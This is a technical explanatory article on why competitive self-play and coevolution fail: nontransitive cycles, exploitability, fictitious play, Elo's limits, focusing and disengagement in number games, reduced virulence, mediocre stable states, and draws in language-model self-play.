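# Nontransitive Cycles, Exploiter Agents and Other Failures of Competitive Self-Play

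## Self-play, cycles and what counts as progress

Competitive self-play trains an artificial agent by having it play against itself, its own past versions or other agents that are also learning. Coevolution, the evolutionary version, keeps a population of candidate solutions and copies the fitter ones with small random changes. An individual's fitness depends on its results against other individuals instead of on a fixed test. Both methods have produced very strong game players, but they also fail in ways that training on a fixed task does not, because the opponents change along with the learner and the measure of success changes with them.

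The idea of training a program against an improving opponent is nearly as old as machine learning. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, improved his checkers program by having it play a copy of itself. Around 1990 the computer scientist Daniel Hillis evolved sorting networks (fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order) against a second population of test lists, which gained fitness by exposing the networks' errors. Both methods were appealing because the opponents start easy and get harder as the learner improves, so nobody has to design a curriculum.

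Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that equally skilled opponents also preserve the learning signal. In games such as chess and Go, the probability of winning roughly follows an S-shaped curve of the difference in skill. The curve is almost flat against a far weaker opponent, because the agent wins nearly every game and small changes to its play make no visible difference. Against an opponent of equal skill the curve is steep, so small changes have a clearer effect on how often the agent wins.

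### Payoff tables and the self-play loop

The trouble shows up already in very small games. In a symmetric zero-sum game, two players choose from the same list of strategies, one player's gain is the other's loss, and swapping seats swaps the payoffs. A payoff table lists the outcome of every pairing. For rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win, the row player receives:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
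|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Reflecting the table across its diagonal flips the sign of every entry. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to define symmetry. The rows and columns can be single moves or whole chess programs. For chess programs, each entry is the row program's probability of beating the column program, minus one half.

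The simplest form of self-play is a loop over such a table, which is usually far too large to write down. Each round holds the current agent fixed and searches for an agent that scores better against it, ideally a best response, meaning a strategy that scores as well as possible against that opponent. The new agent then becomes the current agent, and the loop repeats. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this loop relies on the assumption that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions.

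The assumption holds in a transitive game, where every agent has a rating and the payoff between two agents is the difference between their ratings. An agent that does better against one opponent must have a higher rating, so it also does better against all the others. In a nontransitive game, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, so an agent that improves against one opponent may get worse against another.

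Rock-paper-scissors is a pure example of cycling, in which self-play returns to strategies it has already abandoned. Suppose the loop starts from an agent that always plays rock. The best response is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. After three steps the agent is back where it began, although each new version beat the previous one in every game. More computing power only repeats the cycle more times.

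Agents that change gradually cycle too. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) coevolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations. Each player's genome held three numbers that summed to 100, its probabilities of choosing each move, so mutation could easily produce a nearly unbeatable player (33, 33, 34). In each generation, every player met every member of the other population, and higher scorers had more offspring. The populations cycled instead of settling near the even mixture. When one leaned towards rock, the other gained by leaning towards paper, and a full cycle took about 40 generations. A higher mutation rate or stronger selection generally shortened the cycle.

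### Mixed strategies and exploitability

A mixed strategy picks among strategies with fixed probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is the even mixture that the loop fails to reach, where both players choose each move one third of the time. Against such a player, every reply wins, ties and loses equally often, so it scores zero on average.

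In any symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy at least ties, on average, with every opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore use it in place of the "best agent" when no best agent exists. Equilibrium play protects against the worst case, but it does not necessarily exploit weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that mixes the three moves evenly only ties, on average, with an opponent that always plays rock, even though playing paper would win every time.

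Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that protection. In a symmetric zero-sum game it is the expected payoff that the best possible opponent gets against the strategy. Take a player that uses rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. An opponent's three constant replies earn, per game:

- Rock: 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1
- Paper: 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3
- Scissors: 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2

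The best reply is to always play paper. An opponent that mixes moves earns an average of these three numbers, so it cannot do better. The player's exploitability is therefore 0.3. (Published figures may use a different definition. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of methods for large games by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), adds up what both players could gain by deviating, which gives 0.6 when both use this mixture.) The even mixture has an exploitability of 0. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, as does every other agent that the self-play loop visits. By this measure, the loop makes no progress, even though each new agent beats the one before it.

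### Fictitious play

One remedy is to respond to all past opponents instead of only the latest one. George W. Brown described such a procedure in a 1949 RAND Corporation report and published it in 1951 as fictitious play. Each player tallies the opponent's past moves, treats the tally as a mixed strategy, and plays a best response to it. Brown had the players update in turn, whereas later authors mostly have them update simultaneously (Berger 2007, *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*). In a symmetric game where both players start identically, the simultaneous version amounts to one agent playing best responses to its own past moves.

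Let that agent open with rock, and let it stay with its current move whenever two moves tie for best. It answers rock with paper. After three papers, the tally of one rock and three papers makes scissors the better reply, by two points to paper's one. The agent then plays scissors six times before rock overtakes it, then rock nine times, then paper twelve times, and so on, each run three rounds longer than the last. At the end of some of these runs the tallies stand as follows:

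| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 109 | 28 | 36 | 45 | 0.083 |
| 9,964 | 3,403 | 3,240 | 3,321 | 0.008 |

The shares approach one third each. After *n* runs the agent has played 1 + 3*n*(*n* − 1)/2 rounds, and the best reply to the tally would have won *n* points over all of them. Exploitability, in the last column, is those points divided by the number of rounds. Because the number of rounds grows with the square of *n*, exploitability falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

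The agent still cycles. The last run in the table is 243 rocks in a row, and an opponent that met the agent during that run could beat it every time by playing paper. The newest version is as weak as it ever was, and only the average over the agent's history has become safe. Getting an unexploitable player out of fictitious play therefore requires keeping that history and drawing moves from it.

Brown conjectured that the averages would lead to a solution in general, and Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved this for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Her proof covers both the alternating and the simultaneous version. But Berger recounts that Lloyd Shapley later found a non-zero-sum game with three strategies per player in which the averages never converge.

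Fictitious play can be slow even in games where it is guaranteed to converge. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that in all zero-sum games the gap to equilibrium shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved this for a broad family of rock-paper-scissors games with any number of moves, provided both players start alike. The conjecture is false in general. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) presents a game with ten strategies in which the gap shrinks only as one over the cube root of the number of rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) presents games for the fourth root, the fifth root and every higher root. In its fourth-root game, which has 20 strategies, cutting the gap to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with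 100 times in rock-paper-scissors. A guarantee of convergence may therefore be of little practical use, even in a small game.

Modern training systems use the same principle without keeping an exact tally. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes fictitious self-play, in which an agent trains against an even mixture of all its earlier versions. This counters both cycling and forgetting, where the agent loses the ability to beat opponents it could beat before. However, the agent also plays many games against opponents too weak for it to learn from. Later systems reduced this waste by choosing opponents more selectively.

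### Why a single rating cannot hold a cycle

Developers often track self-play with Elo ratings. Each player has a single rating, *r*, and the predicted probability that A beats B is 1/(1 + 10^((*r*B − *r*A)/400)). This depends only on the difference between their ratings, so a 400-point lead means a predicted win rate of about 91%. Elo ratings can't predict the winner of every matchup in rock-paper-scissors, because paper would have to be rated above rock, scissors above paper, and rock above scissors.

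Elo ratings cannot represent a cycle even when they are fitted to the results. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts even odds for every pairing although the winner is certain. The paper also shows that Elo can fit a set of win rates exactly if and only if, for every three players A, B and C, the log odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A sum to zero. In a cycle where each player beats the next 70% of the time, the sum is about 2.5.

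The problem also occurs among serious programs. Balduzzi and colleagues compared an older Go program, Zen, with two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one with a value network (which estimates who is winning) and one with a policy network (which proposes moves). The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to these three programs and five other versions of AlphaGo gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

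Cases this clean are probably rare. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) notes that real games tend to mix transitive and cyclic parts, and the 2019 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues proves that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents splits into a sum of the two. A rising Elo curve is decent evidence about the transitive part but gives no information about the cyclic part, so a specialist opponent that exploits the cyclic part can go unnoticed.

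### The Red Queen

Progress is harder to measure in coevolution than in ordinary evolutionary search, even before anyone fits a rating. Ordinary search scores solutions on a fixed test, so a rising score means better solutions. In coevolution, fitness depends on the current opponents, which may also be improving. If predators and prey both become faster, the predators may catch no more prey than before. The biologist Leigh Van Valen named this effect in 1973 after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

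An experimenter therefore can't tell from a flat fitness curve whether the players are improving. Cartlidge and Bullock argue that relative fitness cannot distinguish steady improvement from cycling or random drift. The curve may also be flat because one side wins so consistently that selection has no fitness differences to act on (disengagement), or because both sides have settled into poor play (a mediocre stable state).

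One way to check for progress is to play the newest agents against old opponents. In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced a plot of such contests, in which the best individual of each generation meets the best opponent from every earlier generation and shading shows who won. Steady progress should give a smooth gradient, and regular cycling should give diagonal stripes. Cartlidge and Bullock collected 22 of these plots from the literature and found eight with the gradient, four with no progress and none with regular stripes. The other ten showed an irregular patchwork, which either irregular cycling or drift could produce in Cartlidge and Bullock's own experiments.

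Even a perfect gradient would cover only opponents that have already existed. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress, against current competitors, historical progress, against earlier ones, and global progress, which includes opponents not yet met. They judged that competitive coevolution experiments had so far shown no long-term global progress, and that the most common outcome was a cycle in which agents drop and rediscover similar strategies. But by then programs trained through self-play had already surpassed the best humans at chess and Go, so the method can build a great deal of skill.

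Neither record shows how far that skill extends beyond the opponents that produced it. An observer who has seen only rock and paper will reasonably conclude that paper is the stronger strategy, and no result will contradict this until somebody plays scissors. Similarly, an agent that beats every opponent found so far in training may still lose to a strategy the training run has not yet found. It is therefore unclear whether beating each new opponent adds up to general strength.

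## Cycling and narrow specialisation in number games

One way to study that question is to invent games in which general strength is obvious, as Watson and Pollack did in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001). Each individual is one or more numbers, and higher numbers are better. The experimenter can read an individual's quality from its genome, but selection depends only on the results of contests. Watson and Pollack could introduce one difficulty at a time by changing the rule that decides a contest. When coevolution failed in more complicated domains, researchers often blamed nontransitive cycles but had little means of checking.

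### One number

In the simplest game, each individual is a string of 100 bits, its number is the count of ones, and the higher number wins. Cartlidge (2004) points out in *Rules of Engagement* that this would be a trivial problem for ordinary evolution, because the count could serve as the fitness score.

Noble's lecture slides, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, describe Watson and Pollack's runs with two populations of 25. Both populations climbed to the maximum when each individual met 15 members of the other population. With only one opponent per individual, the populations periodically lost the gradient that selection depends on (disengagement).

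Researchers can also use the game to quantify the Red Queen effect. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) defines apparent fitness in such a game as the number of sampled opponents with lower true quality. An individual with 50 ones therefore has an apparent fitness of 15 against a sample of 15 opponents with 40 ones each, but 0 if they have 60 each. Apparent fitness can overestimate or underestimate true quality, and *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) adds that the gap between the two changes during a run.

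If both populations start with all zeros and improve at the same pace, their true quality climbs from 0 towards 100 while their apparent fitness stays near one half. Cartlidge graphed both measures for his own version of the game, in which a draw earned half a point, so the two populations' average scores always added up to about one.

### Deciding by the largest difference

In the second game, each individual has ten numbers, each with a maximum of 10. A contest compares two individuals only on the number where they differ most, and the one with the higher value wins. The best possible individual has a 10 for every number.

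This rule favours specialists. Suppose a specialist has 10 on the first dimension and 3 on the other nine, and a generalist has 6 on all ten. The specialist leads by 4 on the first dimension and trails by 3 on each of the others, so the first dimension decides. The specialist wins even though its numbers add up to 37 and the generalist's add up to 60.

Noble reports that the populations specialised on a few dimensions at a time and that no true generalists evolved. This is focusing, where individuals improve on one dimension while others decay. The decay happens because selection acts only on the dimension that decides contests, so mutations that lower the other numbers are not selected against. But an opponent with 6 on the first dimension, 10 on the second and 3 on the rest beats the specialist, because its lead of 7 on the second dimension outweighs its deficit of 4 on the first. The competition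 can then move to the second dimension while the first decays.

Cartlidge illustrates the same problem with tennis players. If one population has slow reactions, the other gains by hitting the ball harder, and both may end up competing on power alone. Players bred this way neglect agility, accuracy and stamina, so an all-rounder would give them trouble.

The second game allows cycles when it is played with three or more numbers. For example, (5, 5, 0) beats (2, 7, 2), which beats (4, 4, 4), which beats (5, 5, 0). With two numbers, cycles are impossible because the larger difference always outweighs the smaller one, so the rule amounts to comparing totals. Watson and Pollack's game used ten numbers, so it allowed cycles as well as focusing, and its runs cannot fully separate the two.

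### Deciding by the smallest difference

The third game reverses the rule and compares two individuals on the dimension where they differ least. Two numbers per individual are now enough for a cycle, as with *a* = (1, 6), *b* = (4, 5) and *c* = (2, 4).

| Contest | Gap on first number | Gap on second number | Deciding comparison | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* against *b* | 3 | 1 | second number, 6 to 5 | *a* |
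| *b* against *c* | 2 | 1 | second number, 5 to 4 | *b* |
| *c* against *a* | 1 | 2 | first number, 2 to 1 | *c* |

The cycle has the same form as rock-paper-scissors, but here the two numbers also measure whether the learner is improving, independently of who wins. A learner that starts at *b* can move to *a*, which beats *b*, and then to *c*, which beats *a*. Its total falls from 9 to 7 to 6, and it ends up lower on both numbers than when it started, even though it beat its previous version at each step. It can then return to *b* and repeat the cycle.

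Watson and Pollack's runs of this game, again with ten numbers, showed what Noble calls relativism. Success depends on the opponent, so apparent fitness can stay level while true quality drifts. In Noble's reading of the graphs, selection pushed true quality down rather than just letting it drift, and individuals with better scores had lower true quality.

### Why cycles need not stop progress

A game can contain cycles and still reward improvement on average. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, proved this for the two-number version of the smallest-difference game. Their learner is close to the simplest possible. It is a hill-climber that holds one individual, mutates it at random and keeps the mutant if it beats its parent. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, and the numbers have no upper limit.

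Half of all mutations win under this rule. Half of those winners raise both numbers. The other half raise one number a little and lower the other by more, as in the step from *b* to *a*, which partly cancels the gains. If the largest possible mutation has length 1, the average winning mutation raises each number by about 0.12, compared with about 0.30 in a game that simply compares totals. The cycles therefore slow the hill-climber by a bit more than half, but it still moves steadily upwards. Funes and Pujals also proved that the chance of a much later individual losing to an early one approaches zero.

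Their theorem applies to any game where the winning directions are the same from every starting point. What matters is where the average winning step leads:

- If the average step beats the starting point, the hill-climber makes lasting progress.
- If the winning steps cancel out exactly, it wanders at random.
- If the average step leads to individuals that lose to the starting point, later generations become almost certain to lose to their ancestors, even though each one beat its parent.

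The last case can arise when two groups of winning directions lie on either side of a losing one. Steps to the left and steps to the right both win, but their sum goes into the losing region. Funes and Pujals found that choosing the winner of a tournament among many mutants can fix this, because the choice then concentrates on the largest group of winning directions. Neither this method nor accepting only mutants that beat each of the last several generations helps when the steps cancel exactly. Exact cancellation requires a perfectly balanced game, and Funes and Pujals note that a game picked at random has zero probability of being one.

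One likely reason that true quality fell in Watson and Pollack's runs is that their numbers had a ceiling. Funes and Pujals proved that in a bounded space the hill-climber approaches the best corner but never settles there. If both numbers are whole and stop at 10, the only pair that beats an individual at (9, 9) with a higher total is (10, 10). Sixteen pairs beat it with a lower total, including (10, 4), which wins because the two individuals differ least on the first number. Near the ceiling, an individual therefore has few ways to win by improving but still has many ways to win by getting worse. No pair beats (10, 10), so the difficulty is reaching it by small winning steps.

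Mutation adds to the problem because a random change to a string of mostly ones is more likely to remove a one than to add one. When mutation favoured neither bit, Cartlidge's strings drifted back towards half ones whenever selection stopped working. But this drift cannot explain the whole decline if Noble is right that selection itself was lowering quality.

### From number games to other problems

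These games matter more because other problems share their structure. In *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, Bucci and Pollack (2003) proved that a large class of coevolution problems can be expressed as number games, because their individuals fit into a space with several numerical dimensions and an ordering in which higher is better.

The way to see how this can work, even for a game with cycles, is to use an individual's results as its coordinates. Score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a contest against oneself as 0. The results against *a*, *b* and *c*, in that order, are then:

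- *a*: (0, 1, −1)
- *b*: (−1, 0, 1)
- *c*: (1, −1, 0)

One individual is better than another outright if it does at least as well on every coordinate and better on at least one. By this standard, none of the three is better than any other. Going by the original numbers, *b* seemed to make *c* redundant, but *c* can beat *a*, which *b* cannot. The cycle remains, now as three individuals that are each good at something different. A learner that moves around it gains on one coordinate while losing on another, so cycling in this form looks a lot like focusing.

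Bucci and Pollack also tested a simple algorithm designed to counter both focusing and relativism. They found that focusing in transitive games could cause coevolutionary algorithms more trouble than intransitivity did, although they had expected nontransitive games to be harder. Checking that a game contains no cycles therefore does not rule out failure, and they advise practitioners to be as wary of focusing as of intransitivity.

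The harm from focusing probably depends on the algorithm as well as the game. Funes and Pujals analysed a focusing game defined by Bucci, in which an individual wins if it is higher on either number, so both players can win the same contest. Their hill-climber makes steady progress there too. However, their result concerns the average direction over a long run on an unlimited plane. One number can still rise while the other falls for long stretches, and in a real training run such a stretch may last until training ends.

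More recent work has looked for coordinates that represent cycles directly. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) represents symmetric zero-sum games as weighted sums of disc games. In a disc game, each player is a point in a plane, and the payoff to (*x*₁, *y*₁) against (*x*₂, *y*₂) is *x*₁*y*₂ − *x*₂*y*₁. A point beats every point that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, so three points spaced evenly around a circle play rock-paper-scissors. A player's best direction to move depends only on the opponent's position, which simplifies the mathematics.

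### How far the toy results reach

Watson and Pollack's experiments are good evidence that a few features are enough to make coevolution fail, because a setup with two populations of 25 and a handful of numbers contains little else that could cause the failure. The experiments are much weaker evidence about how often this happens in practice. Watson and Pollack chose the comparison rules to produce these failures, and few real contests depend on whichever skill the two players are most closely matched in.

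The experimenter also chooses the measure of true quality. This choice doesn't matter for an individual with the maximum on every dimension, which cannot lose under any of the three rules, but it does matter for lower-scoring individuals. For example, *c* beats *a* despite having a lower total. Part of the "failure" in the smallest-difference game is therefore that selection rewards winning while the graph shows the total. Someone who cares only about winning might not mind if the total falls.

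Some real problems do have an outside measure. When Hillis evolved his sorting networks, he tested the best network of each generation on every possible input list and plotted the share it sorted correctly. He could do this because the number of lists was finite and each was quick to test. For backgammon, Pollack and other colleagues measured their evolved players against a fixed program called PUBEVAL. A fixed opponent is easier to arrange, but Cartlidge notes that it measures progress only while the players still get different results against it.

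In backgammon, unlike in the number games, a simple coevolutionary hill-climber much like the one Funes and Pujals analysed found successful strategies. Cartlidge reports a common explanation, that backgammon's dice and reversibility make it unusually well suited to coevolution, and he judges that the method has done less well in other games. In Texas Hold'em poker, where bluffing makes success depend heavily on the opponents, Noble and Watson got better results by treating performance against each opponent as a separate dimension than by using a standard coevolutionary algorithm. That fits the diagnosis from the number games, although one comparison in one game is weak evidence.

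Proofs about coevolution have started to cover real games too. *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) bounds the running time of coevolution on impartial combinatorial games, in which both players have the same moves available. One example is Nim, where players take turns removing objects from piles. These games have no chance moves or hidden information, and one side can force a win from any position. This means there is a perfect strategy for the algorithm to find, which makes these games an easier test than poker.

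## One-sided contests and mediocre stability in host–parasite coevolution

Hillis evolved sorting networks against test lists. At the start of a run, it is much easier to find a list that a network fails to sort than a network that sorts most lists. Such imbalances are common when two populations coevolve. Researchers often call the population of solutions the hosts and the population of test problems the parasites.

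### How a one-sided contest stops both sides learning

Disengagement begins when the parasites are winning nearly every contest. In Cartlidge's account, most parasites then beat every host they meet, while a few sometimes lose. Only those few separate better hosts from worse ones, so the hosts can't improve without them. But losing lowers a parasite's score, and parasites with lower scores leave few offspring. Each generation contains more parasites that no host can beat, until every host scores zero and every parasite has a perfect score.

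Selection then becomes random because individuals with equal scores are equally likely to reproduce. Mutations build up unchecked, and both sides deteriorate until they happen to become competitive with each other again.

The wait can be short if a small change is enough. In one of Cartlidge and Bullock's rock-paper-scissors runs, one whole population was playing scissors and the other rock. The losers soon switched to rock, which earned them draws.

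It can also be very long. *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) returned to the number game, in which the 100-bit string with more ones wins. Cartlidge and Bullock again coevolved two populations of 25 and tested each individual against five opponents. To favour the parasites, they made 75% of parasite mutations produce a one, compared with 50% for the hosts. In a typical run, the populations disengaged between generations 150 and 175, and again between 250 and 500. The parasites drifted back to about 75 ones and the hosts to about 50, so both got worse but the gap between them remained. When Cartlidge raised the parasites' figure to 90%, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and did not recover.

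### Rewarding parasites that sometimes lose

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy, reduced virulence, comes from biology. A parasite that kills its hosts too quickly has less time to spread. When Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits, it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but became less deadly in the following years. Ordinary coevolutionary algorithms don't select for lower virulence, because every extra win raises a parasite's fitness.

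Reduced virulence changes how wins translate into fitness. Let *x* be a parasite's score divided by the best parasite's score in that generation, so the best parasite always has *x* = 1. Its fitness is

*f*(*x*, λ) = 2*x*/λ − *x*²/λ²

where the virulence λ is between 0.5 and 1. This is the same as 1 − (1 − *x*/λ)², so fitness peaks at *x* = λ and falls on either side. For example:

| Score relative to the best parasite | Fitness at λ = 1 (maximum) | Fitness at λ = 0.75 (moderate) | Fitness at λ = 0.5 (null) |
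|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

At λ = 1, more wins always mean higher fitness, as in ordinary coevolution. At λ = 0.75, a parasite's fitness is highest when it wins three quarters as often as the parasite with the most wins.

Cartlidge and Bullock repeated their run with the same random seed but switched to moderate virulence at generation 250, which prevented the second spell of disengagement. With moderate virulence from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout. Cartlidge found that this also worked with the 90% mutation bias, but switching after the populations had disengaged made no difference. This is because when every parasite wins every contest, they all have *x* = 1 in the formula and therefore equal fitness, whatever the value of λ.

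Lower virulence can still prolong contact between the populations once chance restores it. If one parasite finally loses to one host, at λ = 1 it will probably leave no offspring, and the populations will separate again. At a lower λ, that parasite has the highest fitness in its population, so later hosts get more opponents they can learn from.

Easier opponents also put less pressure on the hosts to improve. To measure this effect, Cartlidge had a single population compete against itself, which guaranteed that it stayed engaged. Over 30 runs, the strings averaged 99.1 ones at maximum virulence, 94.8 at moderate virulence and 75.1 at null virulence. The best setting is therefore the highest λ that keeps the populations engaged, and that value can change during a run.

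These experiments used an artificial advantage that stayed fixed. Sorting networks are a better test because the imbalance comes from the problem itself. Cartlidge evolved networks of 45 comparisons to sort 13 numbers, and gave each parasite 40 lists. He ran each condition 30 times, with populations of 25 to 225. Moderate and null virulence produced better networks than ordinary coevolution, especially in small populations. When he paired hosts and parasites at random, ordinary coevolution did not clearly beat testing on random lists until the populations reached 100. So coevolving the tests can be wasted effort if the populations spend much of the run disengaged.

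Cartlidge also tried adjusting λ automatically, raising it when individuals' scores were spread out and lowering it when they bunched together. This worked well in the number game, but for sorting networks it was no better than a fixed, reduced λ. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) describes a later method that uses machine learning to tune virulence. This method outperformed fixed reduced virulence on sorting networks and maze navigation.

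### Why diversity is not enough

Variety alone is not enough to prevent disengagement, because even a varied population learns nothing if all its members lose to every opponent. Evolutionary computing already had ways to encourage variety, such as resource sharing, in which all the individuals that beat a given opponent split a single point. An individual earns a larger share for beating an opponent that few others can beat, so the population tends to divide into specialists.

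Cartlidge and Bullock compared the two remedies in a coin-matching game, with 50 hosts and 50 parasites. Each individual is a string of 100 letters, H or T. The parasite tosses a coin weighted by its own letters. With 50 Hs the odds are even, and with 60 Hs the coin is about 95% likely to land heads. If it lands heads, the host must match at least 30 of the parasite's Hs to win, and if it lands tails, at least 30 of its Ts. A host made entirely of Hs therefore usually wins on heads but always loses on tails.

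Typical runs went as follows:

| | Without resource sharing | With resource sharing |
|---|---|---|
| **λ = 1** | Hosts cycle between mostly H and mostly T, and sometimes disengage | Hosts split into H and T specialists and stay that way |
| **λ = 0.5** | Hosts become generalists | Hosts split into specialists, then become generalists |

Resource sharing stopped the cycling but also stopped the hosts from improving. If H specialists become more common, they share their wins among more individuals, which favours the T specialists. Parasites that lean towards either letter are easily beaten by one of the two groups, so they stay near an even mix. The hosts win about half their contests, but each one loses whenever the letter it doesn't specialise in comes up.

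With λ = 0.5, parasites gained by letting hosts win more often, so the hosts no longer had to specialise. Any parasite that drifted away from an even mix scored worse against the generalist hosts, which kept the parasites from simply becoming easy to beat. Cartlidge and Bullock designed the game to contain this trap, so the result supports the claim that the two remedies work differently more strongly than the claim that reduced virulence will usually find generalists.

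### Settling for mediocrity

The split between H and T specialists is an example of a mediocre stable state, where agents stop improving although much better play exists. Win rates can't reveal the problem. In a simpler version, where one population generates coin tosses and another predicts them, a predictor that always guesses heads and one that guesses at random are each right half the time against a fair coin, but only the first will lose every time to a coin that always lands tails.

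A mediocre stable state can also arise when the two sides in effect cooperate. Cartlidge gives the example of two chess populations whose members take turns playing white. If every player deliberately loses as black, each wins half its games without playing well. This arrangement can evolve without anyone intending it, because selection responds only to results.

It is less clear why such an arrangement would last. A mutant that tried to win as black would still get its free wins as white, so it could score above 50% and spread. The arrangement is stable only if such mutants rarely arise or rarely win. That may be true of complicated games, where a single mutation is unlikely to turn a player that always gives up into a competent one.

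Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair's backgammon learner is the best-known case of self-play avoiding mediocre stability. It started with a neural network whose weights were all zero, played it against slightly mutated challengers, and adjusted its weights when a challenger won. Pollack and Blair argued that features of backgammon prevented mediocre stable states. The dice probably help because they vary the positions from game to game and can let a player win despite playing badly, which would make it hard for two players to keep trading easy wins.

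In 1998, Sevan Ficici and Pollack studied the problem in a game where generators produce strings of bits and predictors try to guess them. If generators are rewarded only for being unpredictable, they may become too hard for the predictors to learn from. If both sides are rewarded for correct guesses, a string of identical bits gives everyone a perfect score. Ficici and Pollack therefore used two populations of predictors, one friendly and one hostile, and rewarded generators for being predictable to the friendly population but unpredictable to the hostile one. This pushes generators towards patterns that are difficult but learnable. Cartlidge considers the method complicated because it needs a third population and assumes that a parasite can help one side while defeating the other.

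### Testing champions against their opponents' ancestors

Scores against current opponents can hide all these failures, so Cliff and Miller also test each champion against the other side's past champions and plot the results. They developed the method for simulated pursuers and evaders controlled by neural networks. A run of 256 generations needs 32,896 pairings.

Steady improvement gives a smooth gradient because each champion beats older opponents by larger margins. Regular cycling gives stripes because each champion beats recent opponents, loses to somewhat older ones and beats still older ones. The stripes are diagonal because this pattern shifts by one generation with each new champion.

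Cartlidge and Bullock found that the stripes depend on strategies changing gradually. The stripes appeared clearly when each rock-paper-scissors player consisted of just three probabilities. They then replaced these players with small programs that chose each move based on the opponent's previous moves, so a single mutation could transform a player's behaviour or leave it unchanged. The populations still cycled, but the stripes gave way to an irregular patchwork. Each rectangle in the patchwork marks a period when neither champion changed much.

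Cartlidge and Bullock had to look at the strategies themselves to tell this patchwork from the similar one that random drift produces. Under selection, when one population turned to rock, the other always turned to paper next, whereas under drift these events came in no particular order. This check was easy because they already knew which strategies beat which, but in a more complicated game a researcher may not know what to look for.

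A uniformly shaded plot is also ambiguous. Both sides may be stuck in mediocre play, or both may be populations of perfect rock-paper-scissors players, who tie with everyone on average. During disengagement, even the choice of champion is arbitrary, because every member of a population has the same score.

In 2002, Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen proposed a simpler record that marks a generation only if its champion beats every previously marked champion. This filters out temporary ups and downs, but Cartlidge warns that it discards so much information that researchers should use it alongside the original plots.

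### Draws in language-model self-play

Language models can lose their learning signal in a related way when they train by playing games against themselves. Training rewards choices that lead to better results than expected, so a game teaches nothing if every choice leads to a draw. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, measured how often four models drew. On three hand-written games (noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a trading game), draws rose from 7–13% of games in the first 20 of 200 training steps to 25–31% in the last 20.

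In at least one of the games, the rise in draws may not be a sign of mediocre stability. Perfect play in noughts and crosses always leads to a draw, so more draws may mean that the models have learned nearly everything there is to learn about the game. But in the trading game, two players who refuse every offer also draw, however badly they trade. Li and colleagues report a single draw rate for all three games, so it is unclear how much each game contributed to the rise.

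To fix this, they had a language model write 26 more games and then vary the rules, board sizes and presentation, for a total of 336 variants. They screened out new games that always ended in draws under random play, or in which fewer than a quarter of the matches between two simple test programs had a winner. On this broader set, draws made up 3–7% of matches early in training and 5–15% at the end. Draws still increased in seven of the eight runs, so the broader set reduced the problem, although Li and colleagues describe it as removing the problem.

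Fewer draws did not reliably lead to larger gains on 13 tests of general reasoning. With the same training method, three of the four models gained more from self-play on the three original games than on the broader set, and two got slightly worse after training on the broader set. One possible reason is that the method kept a separate running average of results for each variant, and there were so many variants that each came up only a few times. Li and colleagues' new method, which pools information across variants, improved all four models by 0.3 to 2.8 points when they trained on the broader set.

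## Solution concepts and guarantees of progress

A rise in draws can mean that two players have mastered a game or that their progress has stalled. Distinguishing the two requires a definition of good play. In ordinary optimisation, the scoring function provides this definition. Coevolution has no fixed scoring function, so the experimenter has to specify the goal separately with a solution concept, a rule that defines which strategies, or sets of strategies, count as solutions.

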